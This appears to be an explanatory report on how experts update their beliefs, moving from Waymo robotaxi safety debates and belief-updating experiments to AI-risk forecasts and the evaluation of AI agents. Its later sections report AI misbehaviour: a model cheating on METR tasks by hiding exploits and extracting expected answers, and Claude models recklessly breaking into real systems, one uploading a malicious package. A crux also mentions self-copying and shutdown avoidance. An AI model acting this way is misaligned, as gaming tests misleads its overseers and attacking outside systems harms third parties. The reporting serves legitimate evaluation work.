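In 2018 many readers called Brooks a pessimist, but by January 2022 he thought he had been "overly optimistic". He had expected special freeway lanes with equipment to guide driverless cars, and garages where cars would park themselves. He considered both achievable within a few years. He changed his mind when he saw that almost nobody was working on either, because the industry had decided to build cars that needed no outside help. He marked his forecast about the lanes as too optimistic, although it was technically right by his own rules. He also admits that Tesla's promises about owners renting out their cars as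 driverless taxis misled him.

Car companies left a poorer record of their reasons. They postponed or withdrew several of the forecasts Brooks had collected in 2017, which suggests that someone at these companies lost confidence, but the changes alone don't show why.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly changed his targets with little visible loss of confidence. In April 2019 he predicted a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020, but there were none. In October 2025 he promised 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of that year. By November, according to Brooks, the plan was to double a fleet of about 30, with an employee still in the front passenger seat. A miss that large should make a forecaster less confident in the next target, as well as changing its date.

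### Zipper and Piper read the same data

On January 6, 2026, David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argued in Bloomberg that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer than human drivers. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied that month in The Argument with *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. Both writers relied on Waymo's figures through September 2025.

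They agreed on more than their headlines suggest. Both thought there had been too few fatal crashes for a firm conclusion and accepted that robotaxis could draw passengers from safer public transport. They disagreed because of three choices.

Zipper gave most weight to deaths, while Piper gave most weight to injuries and airbag deployments, arguing that researchers studying a very rare outcome normally turn to a related, more common one. Zipper asked about robotaxis in general, but Piper asked about Waymo because a city decides whether to admit a particular company. Piper compared Zipper's approach to judging airliners by the crashes of home-built planes. Zipper also asked whether governments should rely on driverless cars to improve road safety when speed limiters and safer streets might cost less. Piper answered that allowing Waymo to operate costs a city nothing.

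Zipper and Piper both misstated the death rate for American drivers. According to Piper, Zipper first wrote that Americans drive 123 million miles per death, which made Waymo look almost twice as deadly as human drivers. Bloomberg later corrected the figure to 80 million, which reduced the gap to 25%. Piper's article also needed a correction, from 1.26 deaths per 100,000 miles to 1.26 per 100 million. Piper also calculated that human drivers go about 56 million miles for each fatal crash they are involved in. By that measure Waymo did slightly better, at 64 million, though Piper put little weight on so few crashes.

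They also disagreed about trust. Zipper quoted Liu's complaint that he lacked the raw data. Piper consulted Timothy Lee, whose newsletter *Understanding AI* regularly checks Waymo's crash reports and has occasionally found errors. Lee could think of nothing obvious that Waymo should add to its crash statistics. He agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but said "no one else has picked up the baton". Neither Lee's answer nor Piper's article addressed Liu's request for designed experiments, which crash data cannot satisfy.

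The arithmetic of belief shows how far apart two such readers could reasonably be. Suppose one sees a 5% chance that Waymo's comparison is broken and would have looked favorable regardless, and the other sees a 30% chance. The evidence can then carry a likelihood ratio of at most 20 for the first reader and 3.3 for the second. If both start at 50% and the result comes close to those limits, they should end at about 95% and 77%. To finish at 50%, the more suspicious reader would have to start at about 23%. (Neither Zipper nor Piper gave such numbers.)

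On Waymo's crash rate, Piper had the better argument in January, and IIHS strengthened it in July by continuing Lee's work. Zipper wrote in his summary that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. That was fair for Zoox and Tesla but too skeptical for Waymo. His warnings about new software and additional traffic hold up better because they concern the future, and a low crash rate in the past can't show whether they are right.

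### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the experts and commentators by the three responses defined at the start. It leaves out Zipper and Piper, who each contributed a single article.

| Case | Claim at stake | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Average | Updated in proportion | Made its own count, accepted the result and limited it to Waymo's present scale |
| Brooks | Timing | Updated in part | Accepted remote help for his fifty-city forecast but left the 2032 forecast open |
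| Second Thoughts | Average | Updated, then overshot | Waited for a larger study, then claimed more than it showed |
| Koopman on deaths | Average | Held because the evidence is weak | Waymo has not driven far enough, even by his 2024 formula |
| Koopman on injuries | Average | Closest to moving the standard | Calls lower crash rates a minimum but grants only an "apparent" reduction |
| Cummings | Expansion | Held because the evidence is weak | Waymo has not published how often its cars receive help |
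| Liu | Average | Held because the evidence was weak | Spoke before the IIHS study, and nobody has run the experiments he wants |
| Slotkin | Average and expansion | Unclear | His op-ed gives his conclusion but no earlier position |
| Musk | Timing | None of the three | Replaced targets after missing them |

Nobody in the table clearly raised a standard after Waymo met it. Koopman's position on deaths will face a fair test if Waymo reaches 775 million miles with no further fatal crashes. If he then asked for more miles without conceding anything, he would belong in the third group.

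Nine rows about eight people and organizations can't show how experts in general behave. These are public figures, and some have an audience that expects them to be skeptical or enthusiastic, which makes it harder for them to reverse their position. An engineer who changed their mind may have published nothing about it. Public statements can also differ from private beliefs. Koopman may be more impressed by Waymo's injury record than his public statements suggest, and Harkey may have been convinced long before July. Even where someone's position changed soon after a study appeared, the dates alone don't prove that the study changed it.

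## Experiments and surveys on how experts update

Experiments can show what changes an expert's mind more directly than public statements can. Researchers ask people what they believe, show them evidence and ask again, and in the best designs they randomly assign the evidence each person sees. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on vehicle safety engineers. The closest studies involve psychologists, development officials, mayors, and people who build AI or forecast its progress.

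### Psychologists and replications

Three large projects repeated the experiments behind 51 prominent findings in psychology and confirmed only 55% of the findings. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) used repeats of this kind, called replications, to measure how far psychologists change their minds.

The study's 1,096 participants were all graduate students or more senior. They read summaries of published experiments and estimated the probability that each effect was real, meaning a difference between groups of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. A year or more later, they read the results of a large replication of each experiment and estimated the probability again.

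McDiarmid also asked for a best guess of the effect's size, to work out how far each belief should have moved. Suppose a psychologist guesses 0.25 standard deviations and is 85% sure that the effect exceeds 0.1. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Averaging the guess and the replication result, with more weight on the more precise one, lowers the best estimate to 0.07 and the probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 to 27%.

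| What the replication implied | Average belief before | Average belief after | Where belief should have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists moved in the right direction but stopped short. In terms of odds, they responded to disappointing replications as if the likelihood ratio were about 4, when the benchmark implied about 32. They responded to encouraging ones as if it were about 2, when the benchmark implied about 18. (These ratios come from group averages, so they are rough.)

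The benchmark assumes complete trust in the replication, so a psychologist who suspects, for example, that the new laboratories changed a detail that mattered should move less. By the same formula that limits how far a company's crash figures can move belief, about a 20% chance that the replication would have failed even if the effect were real would justify the average response to disappointing results, and that much doubt seems reasonable. But the response to encouraging results would require about a 50% chance that the replication would have succeeded even if the effect were trivial. That is hard to defend for a large experiment that many laboratories ran to a plan registered in advance.

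Distrust can't explain the whole shortfall. Some psychologists gave a replication the highest quality rating and saw only minor differences from the original experiment. Their confidence still ended at 17% when it should have reached 4%, and at 83% when it should have reached 98%.

McDiarmid found little sign of motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion, despite having expected it. Before seeing any results, one group rated the replications' methods and predicted how much various outcomes would change their beliefs. Their beliefs later changed more than they had predicted. Those who had believed most strongly in an effect did not become noticeably more critical of the replication after its results contradicted their belief. Psychologists who considered themselves experts on bias updated no better than the rest, while those who scored higher on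 intellectual humility did slightly better.

These results suggest that a skeptic of driverless cars who concedes too little after a good study may not be trying to protect a position. Most psychologists also conceded too little, apparently without that motive. But about a quarter of the people who completed the first stage did not accept the invitation to the second, and they may have been less open to replications than those who did.

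### Large studies get too little extra weight

How much weight a new study deserves depends on how unsure the reader was beforehand and how precise the study is:

weight on the study = V / (V + S)

V is the variance of the reader's earlier belief, and S is the variance of the study's estimate. Suppose an official thinks that a program raises school enrollment by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so V is 4. A study with a standard error of 1 point should get 80% of the weight, and one with a standard error of 4 points should get 20%. An official who gives each study half the weight updates too little on the first and too much on the second.

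In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much an early-childhood program would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. Those who bought or received the result of a real trial then guessed again. On average, they gave about a third of the weight to the trial and two thirds to their old guess. But 28% of officials did not change their guess, and 15% moved away from the trial's result. Some of this was rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations.

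The officials gave larger trials more weight, but the increase was much smaller than the formula implies. Because S is inversely proportional to sample size, the ratio of the weight on the trial to the weight on the prior belief should grow in proportion to sample size. A trial in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but the ratio was only 1.8 times as large. For two American trials, the ratio should have been 38 times as large but was 5.4 times as large. An official who gave the Jamaican trial 30% of the weight should have given the Colombian one 82%, but the typical official would have given it about 44%.

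Hjort and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since they never asked how sure the officials were. The officials may also have had good reason to be cautious, because a trial in Colombia, however large, measures the program's effect there, and the effect in a Brazilian town could differ. If the true effect typically varies between places by about 0.18 standard deviations, the officials' response to the Colombian and Jamaican trials was about right. For the American pair, variation of 0.08 would be enough to justify their response. Both figures seem plausible, given that the officials' own first guesses varied by 0.22. Similarly, another 100 million miles of driverless cars in Phoenix would do little to show how they will perform in snow.

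Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, largely ruled out this explanation by telling people that the new results were replications of the same program. They surveyed 400 policymakers, aid-agency staff and researchers, mostly at events or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a program on school enrollment, saw two hypothetical results, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly chose whether to show the results with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

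Respondents paid too little attention to the width of the intervals, although the effect was statistically clear in only one of the three main comparisons. They also tended to become overconfident. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, a respondent's 95% range would be 2.2 percentage points wide when the evidence justified 3.2. Bias did not differ significantly between researchers and policymakers, so research experience apparently does little to reduce it.

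People responded more appropriately to a result's precision when they saw sample sizes than when they saw the equivalent confidence intervals. Anyone who publishes crash figures could easily apply this, for example by printing the number of crashes beside each city's rate. Readers would then see at once that Waymo's early Austin result rested on only two crashes.

Nakajima (2021) asked education officials in American states and school districts to choose between studies. The officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research. If transport officials think the same way, Henry Liu will have trouble persuading them to pay for designed experiments when they already have observational data from millions of miles of driving.

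### Good news and bad news

Vivalt and Coville also varied whether the new evidence included a result two percentage points better or two points worse than the respondent had expected. The odds that a respondent gave the new evidence more than half the weight were about twice as high after the better result as after the worse one. In their simulation of six studies, the typical respondent ends up expecting a gain of 4.5 points, while an unbiased one would expect 4.1.

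Hjort and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry among the Brazilian officials and found none. Their test was less precise, partly because the two large trials had also found smaller effects, so it was hard to separate a response to bad news from a response to sample size. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study had the opposite tendency. They updated about three fifths as much as they should have after disappointing replications, but only two fifths as much after encouraging ones.

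In *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, Kozakiewicz (2024) found a strong asymmetry in how people respond to good and bad feedback, but noted that earlier studies disagree about both its size and its direction. So it would be a mistake to assume that experts in general are biased toward optimism.

What people want to be true probably affects their judgment more when their politics are involved. Christensen and Moynihan gave politicians performance data and asked which of several service providers had done best. The politicians answered correctly 92% of the time when the data suited their political beliefs, and 57% when it did not. Requiring people to justify their answers reduced this bias among the general public but strengthened it among politicians. This casts doubt on the hope that public debate will make committed experts more accurate, though concern for reputation may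 not affect engineers the way ideology affects politicians.

Experts can also be right to weigh good and bad results differently, since it makes sense to discount a developer's favorable figures but not its admissions of failure. An expert who followed this rule in an experiment like Vivalt and Coville's would look pessimistic, but the mistake would be applying the rule to data that nobody had a reason to inflate.

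### From belief to decision

People can report a new belief in a survey without changing what they do. Hjort and colleagues checked for this in a second experiment with the mayors of 1,818 municipalities. They invited a random group of the mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came.

The researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later to find out which municipalities were sending such letters. In the comparison group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by about 10 percentage points. Some of this effect may have come from hearing about the letters or being reminded to collect taxes, rather than from the evidence itself. The letters were also cheap and easy to introduce. A city that admits robotaxis takes on more risk and political trouble, so a briefing on crash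 rates would probably have less effect.

In Vivalt and Coville's survey, respondents also divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to the transfers and 5.7 points more to research. People who barely adjust their estimates for uncertainty can still take uncertainty into account when they decide what to fund. A regulator might similarly keep its estimate of a company's crash rate after seeing how uncertain it is, yet approve a smaller fleet and ask for more data.

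### Two camps on AI risk

The experiments above tested responses to new data, but much of the dispute over AI has consisted of arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

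Eleven participants were skeptics. Nine were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, and two were experts on the subject. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

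| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of the policy response to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. The debate itself therefore probably changed people's forecasts even less than the table suggests. Raising the median skeptic's forecast to 20% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

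Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The two sides also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They differed much more on what would follow. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

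Participants may have been rational to update so little, since they had already encountered many of the arguments and people shouldn't update again on an argument they have already taken into account. Still, forecasts of 0.12% and 20% can't both be good estimates of the same risk, so at least one group was far too confident in its initial view.

### What each camp said would change its mind

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers should change their forecasts. A good crux is both informative and reasonably likely to go either way. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how strong the better cruxes were with a hypothetical skeptic whose forecast is 1%. The skeptic gives an event a 20% chance of happening, and would raise the forecast to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. The average of these two forecasts, weighted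 by their chances, is still 1%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than a theoretical argument. The worried group said several more years without such abilities would reassure them. But participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

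The two camps' other cruxes had little in common. The worried participants mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the skeptics wanted to see whether AI helped create lethal technologies or sought power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI ability were weak cruxes for both. A study designed to persuade one camp could therefore have little effect on the other.

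Participants also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. This can be sensible if the peers have seen new evidence. But if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, the group can be slow to respond, and people can overestimate how much independent evidence a few early changes of mind provide.

The project included only 22 people, whom the institute had chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how AI experts respond in general. Researchers in other fields who have worked with their opponents report more movement. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. In many of those collaborations, the participants ran new studies together, which gave them more to respond to than each other's arguments. The percentages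 also rely on participants' own accounts, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues collected before-and-after forecasts.

### Programmers who felt faster

METR also ran a randomized trial in which experts got the direction of an effect wrong. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own software projects for years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each.

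| Who estimated | Estimated effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The programmers, in advance | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

After doing the work, some of it with AI and some without, the programmers gave a second estimate that differed from their first by only four percentage points. Their experience was weak evidence because no programmer did the same task both ways, so none could tell how long a task would otherwise have taken. Fifty smooth robotaxi rides are similarly weak evidence of how a robotaxi compares with an ordinary human driver, who would probably also have completed all fifty without a crash.

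The trial covered experienced programmers working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025, so it did not show that AI slows programmers down in general. Its 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both intervals included zero.

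By the time of the follow-up, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the benefit. The first trial should have made experts much less confident in programmers' own reports of their speed, but experts should also have expected the measured slowdown to become out of date as the tools improved. Koopman worries about crediting new driving software with an old version's record, and an old AI tool's poor record can be misleading in the same way.

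### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

A forecaster's revisions can show how well they update, without any estimate of a likelihood ratio. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to raise their forecast on average should raise it now. Suppose a forecaster at 30% knows that a coming test will move the forecast to either 60% or 15%. They must then give the higher result a one-in-three chance, or 30% was the wrong starting number. Over many years, a good forecaster's revisions should therefore have no predictable direction. Elon Musk's dates for driverless Teslas fail this test because he repeatedly moved them later.

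Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

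Todd also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In March 2025, Todd argued that the main drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

Experts did better on some questions with short deadlines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with what models achieved that year.

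| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, and the 2025 result had already passed Todd's figure for the following year. None of these three forecasts was too high. Longer-range forecasts could miss by much more. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI models achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

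Forecasters' misses on AI are not independent. A one-time speed-up in AI progress will make hundreds of forecasts too low together, just as one software fault can affect every car in a fleet. Todd's scores are therefore strong evidence that people misjudged this period, but weaker evidence that forecasters are systematically too cautious and will misjudge the next one in the same direction. A forecaster who missed badly should now expect faster progress and give a wider range.

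The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, has said that earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

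Patel's statement gives an earlier view, a new view and the reason for the change, which few of the public statements about driverless cars do. The evidence was hard to dismiss, because others can check a proof without trusting the company whose model produced it. Success in mathematics is strong evidence about AI's ability to do other work with checkable answers, such as much of programming, but weaker evidence about fields where a good result takes years to recognize. The forecast Patel changed was about timing. Participants in the institute's project expected to learn little from progress in most AI abilities about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, so two people could accept Patel's dates and still disagree widely about the danger.

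### How far this carries over to safety engineers

The finding most likely to apply to autonomous systems is probably that experts update in the right direction but not far enough. McDiarmid found this among trained researchers who had plenty of time and no obvious motive to resist changing their minds. There is no particular reason to think engineers are different, although those who work with failure rates every day may handle sample sizes better than mayors do.

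Measuring the shortfall in updating among safety engineers would be harder. In the experiments, a neutral researcher gave people a clear result about an effect that did not change. Evidence about driverless cars often comes from the company that sells the rides, and researchers who ignored engineers' distrust of that company would mistake reasonable caution for stubbornness.

None of these experiments tested how people respond to a single incident, such as a car passing a stopped school bus. They concerned average effects, so they are most relevant to the claim about averages and much less informative about how an engineer would react to evidence of one dangerous fault.

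The participants also answered privately and, unlike Koopman and Brooks, mostly had no earlier public position to defend. The result for politicians is some evidence that having taken a public position makes people more reluctant to admit an error.

California's new mileage reports could let researchers study safety engineers directly. Before anyone publishes a reliable driverless crash rate for a company other than Waymo, researchers could ask a few hundred engineers how likely it is that the company's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers. The engineers would also state how much they trust the company's reports and what they would conclude from several possible results. Once the data came out, a randomly chosen half of the engineers could read the company's analysis and the other half an independent one. The researchers could then compare each engineer's new belief with a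 benchmark that accounted for that engineer's distrust of the company's reports.

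## What is known about AI agents in use

People already use AI agents to write software, monitor email and sort customer requests, so evidence of how they behave is accumulating. Like the evidence about driverless cars, much of it consists of test scores, counts of human intervention, repeated trials and single incidents. But nobody has yet produced a rate of harm per unit of use that outsiders can compare with the rate for people doing the same work, which is the kind of evidence that helped Waymo's case most.

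### What a time horizon measures

The best-known score for agents comes from METR, which pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. An agent then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the results become a single number. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, in effect

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

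where t is how long the task takes a person and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult the work is rather than how long the agent runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

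The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times for long tasks are also mostly guesses, because as of January METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

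The difficulty added by each doubling of the time horizon also varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them half an hour are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that a benchmark can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. An expert can accept that agents are improving very fast without knowing much about what they will be able to do after the next doubling.

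Agents also do worse where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Like a high score for a pedestrian detector, a long time horizon on software tasks measures a real skill, but it is not known how much of the whole job that skill covers.

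### Success half the time, harm one time in a million

Time horizons are good evidence about timing but poor evidence about rare harm, because they measure whether agents complete tasks. An agent can complete its task and still delete somebody's files along the way, whereas a failure usually produces only code that doesn't work.

An agent that scores well on a test may have cheated. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as successes raises the score, even though cheating ought to worry a safety engineer.

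METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But even 99% would be a very low standard for preventing damage. METR runs each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs per model. If a model did nothing harmful in any of them, the zero-failure rule would put its rate of harm below 3 in 1,000. A company whose agents do a million tasks a day could then still have up to 3,000 harmful runs daily. (The true bound is looser, because six runs of one task are not six independent tests.)

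As tasks get longer, agents' success rates also fall differently in real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's internal measurements of the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

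Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. Their success rate falls by only 34 percentage points as tasks lengthen from 12 minutes to about three hours. A curve of METR's form through those two points has a β of about 0.57 and reaches 99% success only for tasks that take a person less than three seconds. The three-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it is extrapolated a long way from two rough numbers. But the curve's flatness suggests that the agents fail some tasks of every length, perhaps because the instructions left something out or the task was impossible, an objection that Naam's critics have raised. Such failures may persist even if horizons double a few more times.

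### How often people step in

AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved. At OpenAI, the need for help varied greatly by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's report.

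The 88% figure is strong evidence that agents cannot yet do this work unsupervised. It is nearly useless for estimating how often they would cause damage because, as with disengagement counts, a person may step in to prevent a disaster or to express a preference.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of why people interrupt agents, based on a sample of half a million interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 32% of cases, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people had received enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Few of these reasons suggest danger, but the correction category doesn't separate minor mistakes, such as a wrong file name, from serious ones, such as a wiped disk.

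The same data show that an intervention rate can rise as trust grows. New users let Claude Code run without having to get approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve actions one at a time, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. This seems plausible, and it would mean that neither rate alone can show whether oversight is improving.

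Approval rates have a similar weakness, because they don't show how carefully users review requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an approval rate of 93% for agents' permission requests. A careful user could reach that rate by refusing every dangerous request and some unhelpful ones, but so could a tired user who refuses 7% at random and therefore approves about 93% of the dangerous ones. A company could tell these users apart by planting requests that look dangerous but do nothing, and counting how many each user refuses.

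The software developer Simon Willison thinks constant approval prompts make people careless. He prefers Anthropic's auto mode, in which software decides whether an action is safe enough to allow, but noted that it would still have failed to prevent an unsafe action in 11% of cases. That miss rate can be more useful than a count of interruptions because it measures how well the safeguard works.

Anthropic interprets its own data as showing a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than people give them. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also compares METR's time horizon for one Claude model, nearly five hours, with the longest stretches of unsupervised work in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. It warns that the two numbers are not directly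 comparable, since the first measures human time and the second measures the agent's. The larger problem is that an agent able to finish a task may still be unsafe to leave alone with it.

### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

A tester can give an agent the same task many times from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with a car on a public road. The results so far are uneven. METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of a little over two hours on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 at least once but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR.

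For someone deciding what to delegate, the first pattern is much better than an even chance of success on every task, because they can give the agent the tasks it always solves and leave the ones it never solves to a person. The difficulties are the middle third, which the agent solves only sometimes, and not knowing in advance which third a new task belongs to.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate measures for these two problems. Consistency on a task is

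(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every time is thus perfectly consistent, which is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes consistency for quality. If the GPT-5 agent succeeded in exactly half its runs on the uncertain third of METR's tasks, its average consistency would be 0.67.

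Predictability measures how well an agent's confidence distinguishes the tasks it completes from the tasks it fails. The tester pairs each successful task with each failed one and counts how often the agent was more confident about the success. If its confidence is uninformative, this happens in about half the pairs. An agent that scores 95% could hand most of its likely failures to a person before doing any damage. Claude Code shows some sign of this ability, since it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may still not be stopping at the right moments.

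Two further measures deal with harm. One is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as a ban on destructive operations. The other is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

| Hypothetical agent | Tasks with a violation | Severity | Rule score | Severity score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
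| A | 1 in 100 | All high | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 10 in 100 | All low | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Agent B looks far better on the average, but over 100 tasks its violations have a total weight of 2.5, compared with 1 for A. Whether A is the safer choice depends on whether one destroyed database is worse than ten trivial slips, a comparison the average hides. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes reporting such measures separately for this kind of reason, along with recurring failures and how long the agent takes to return to a safe state.

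Test runs of an AI agent are easier to repeat than road miles, but testers still tend to do too few of them. After six runs of one task without a failure, the failure rate on that task could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious public incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks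 recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

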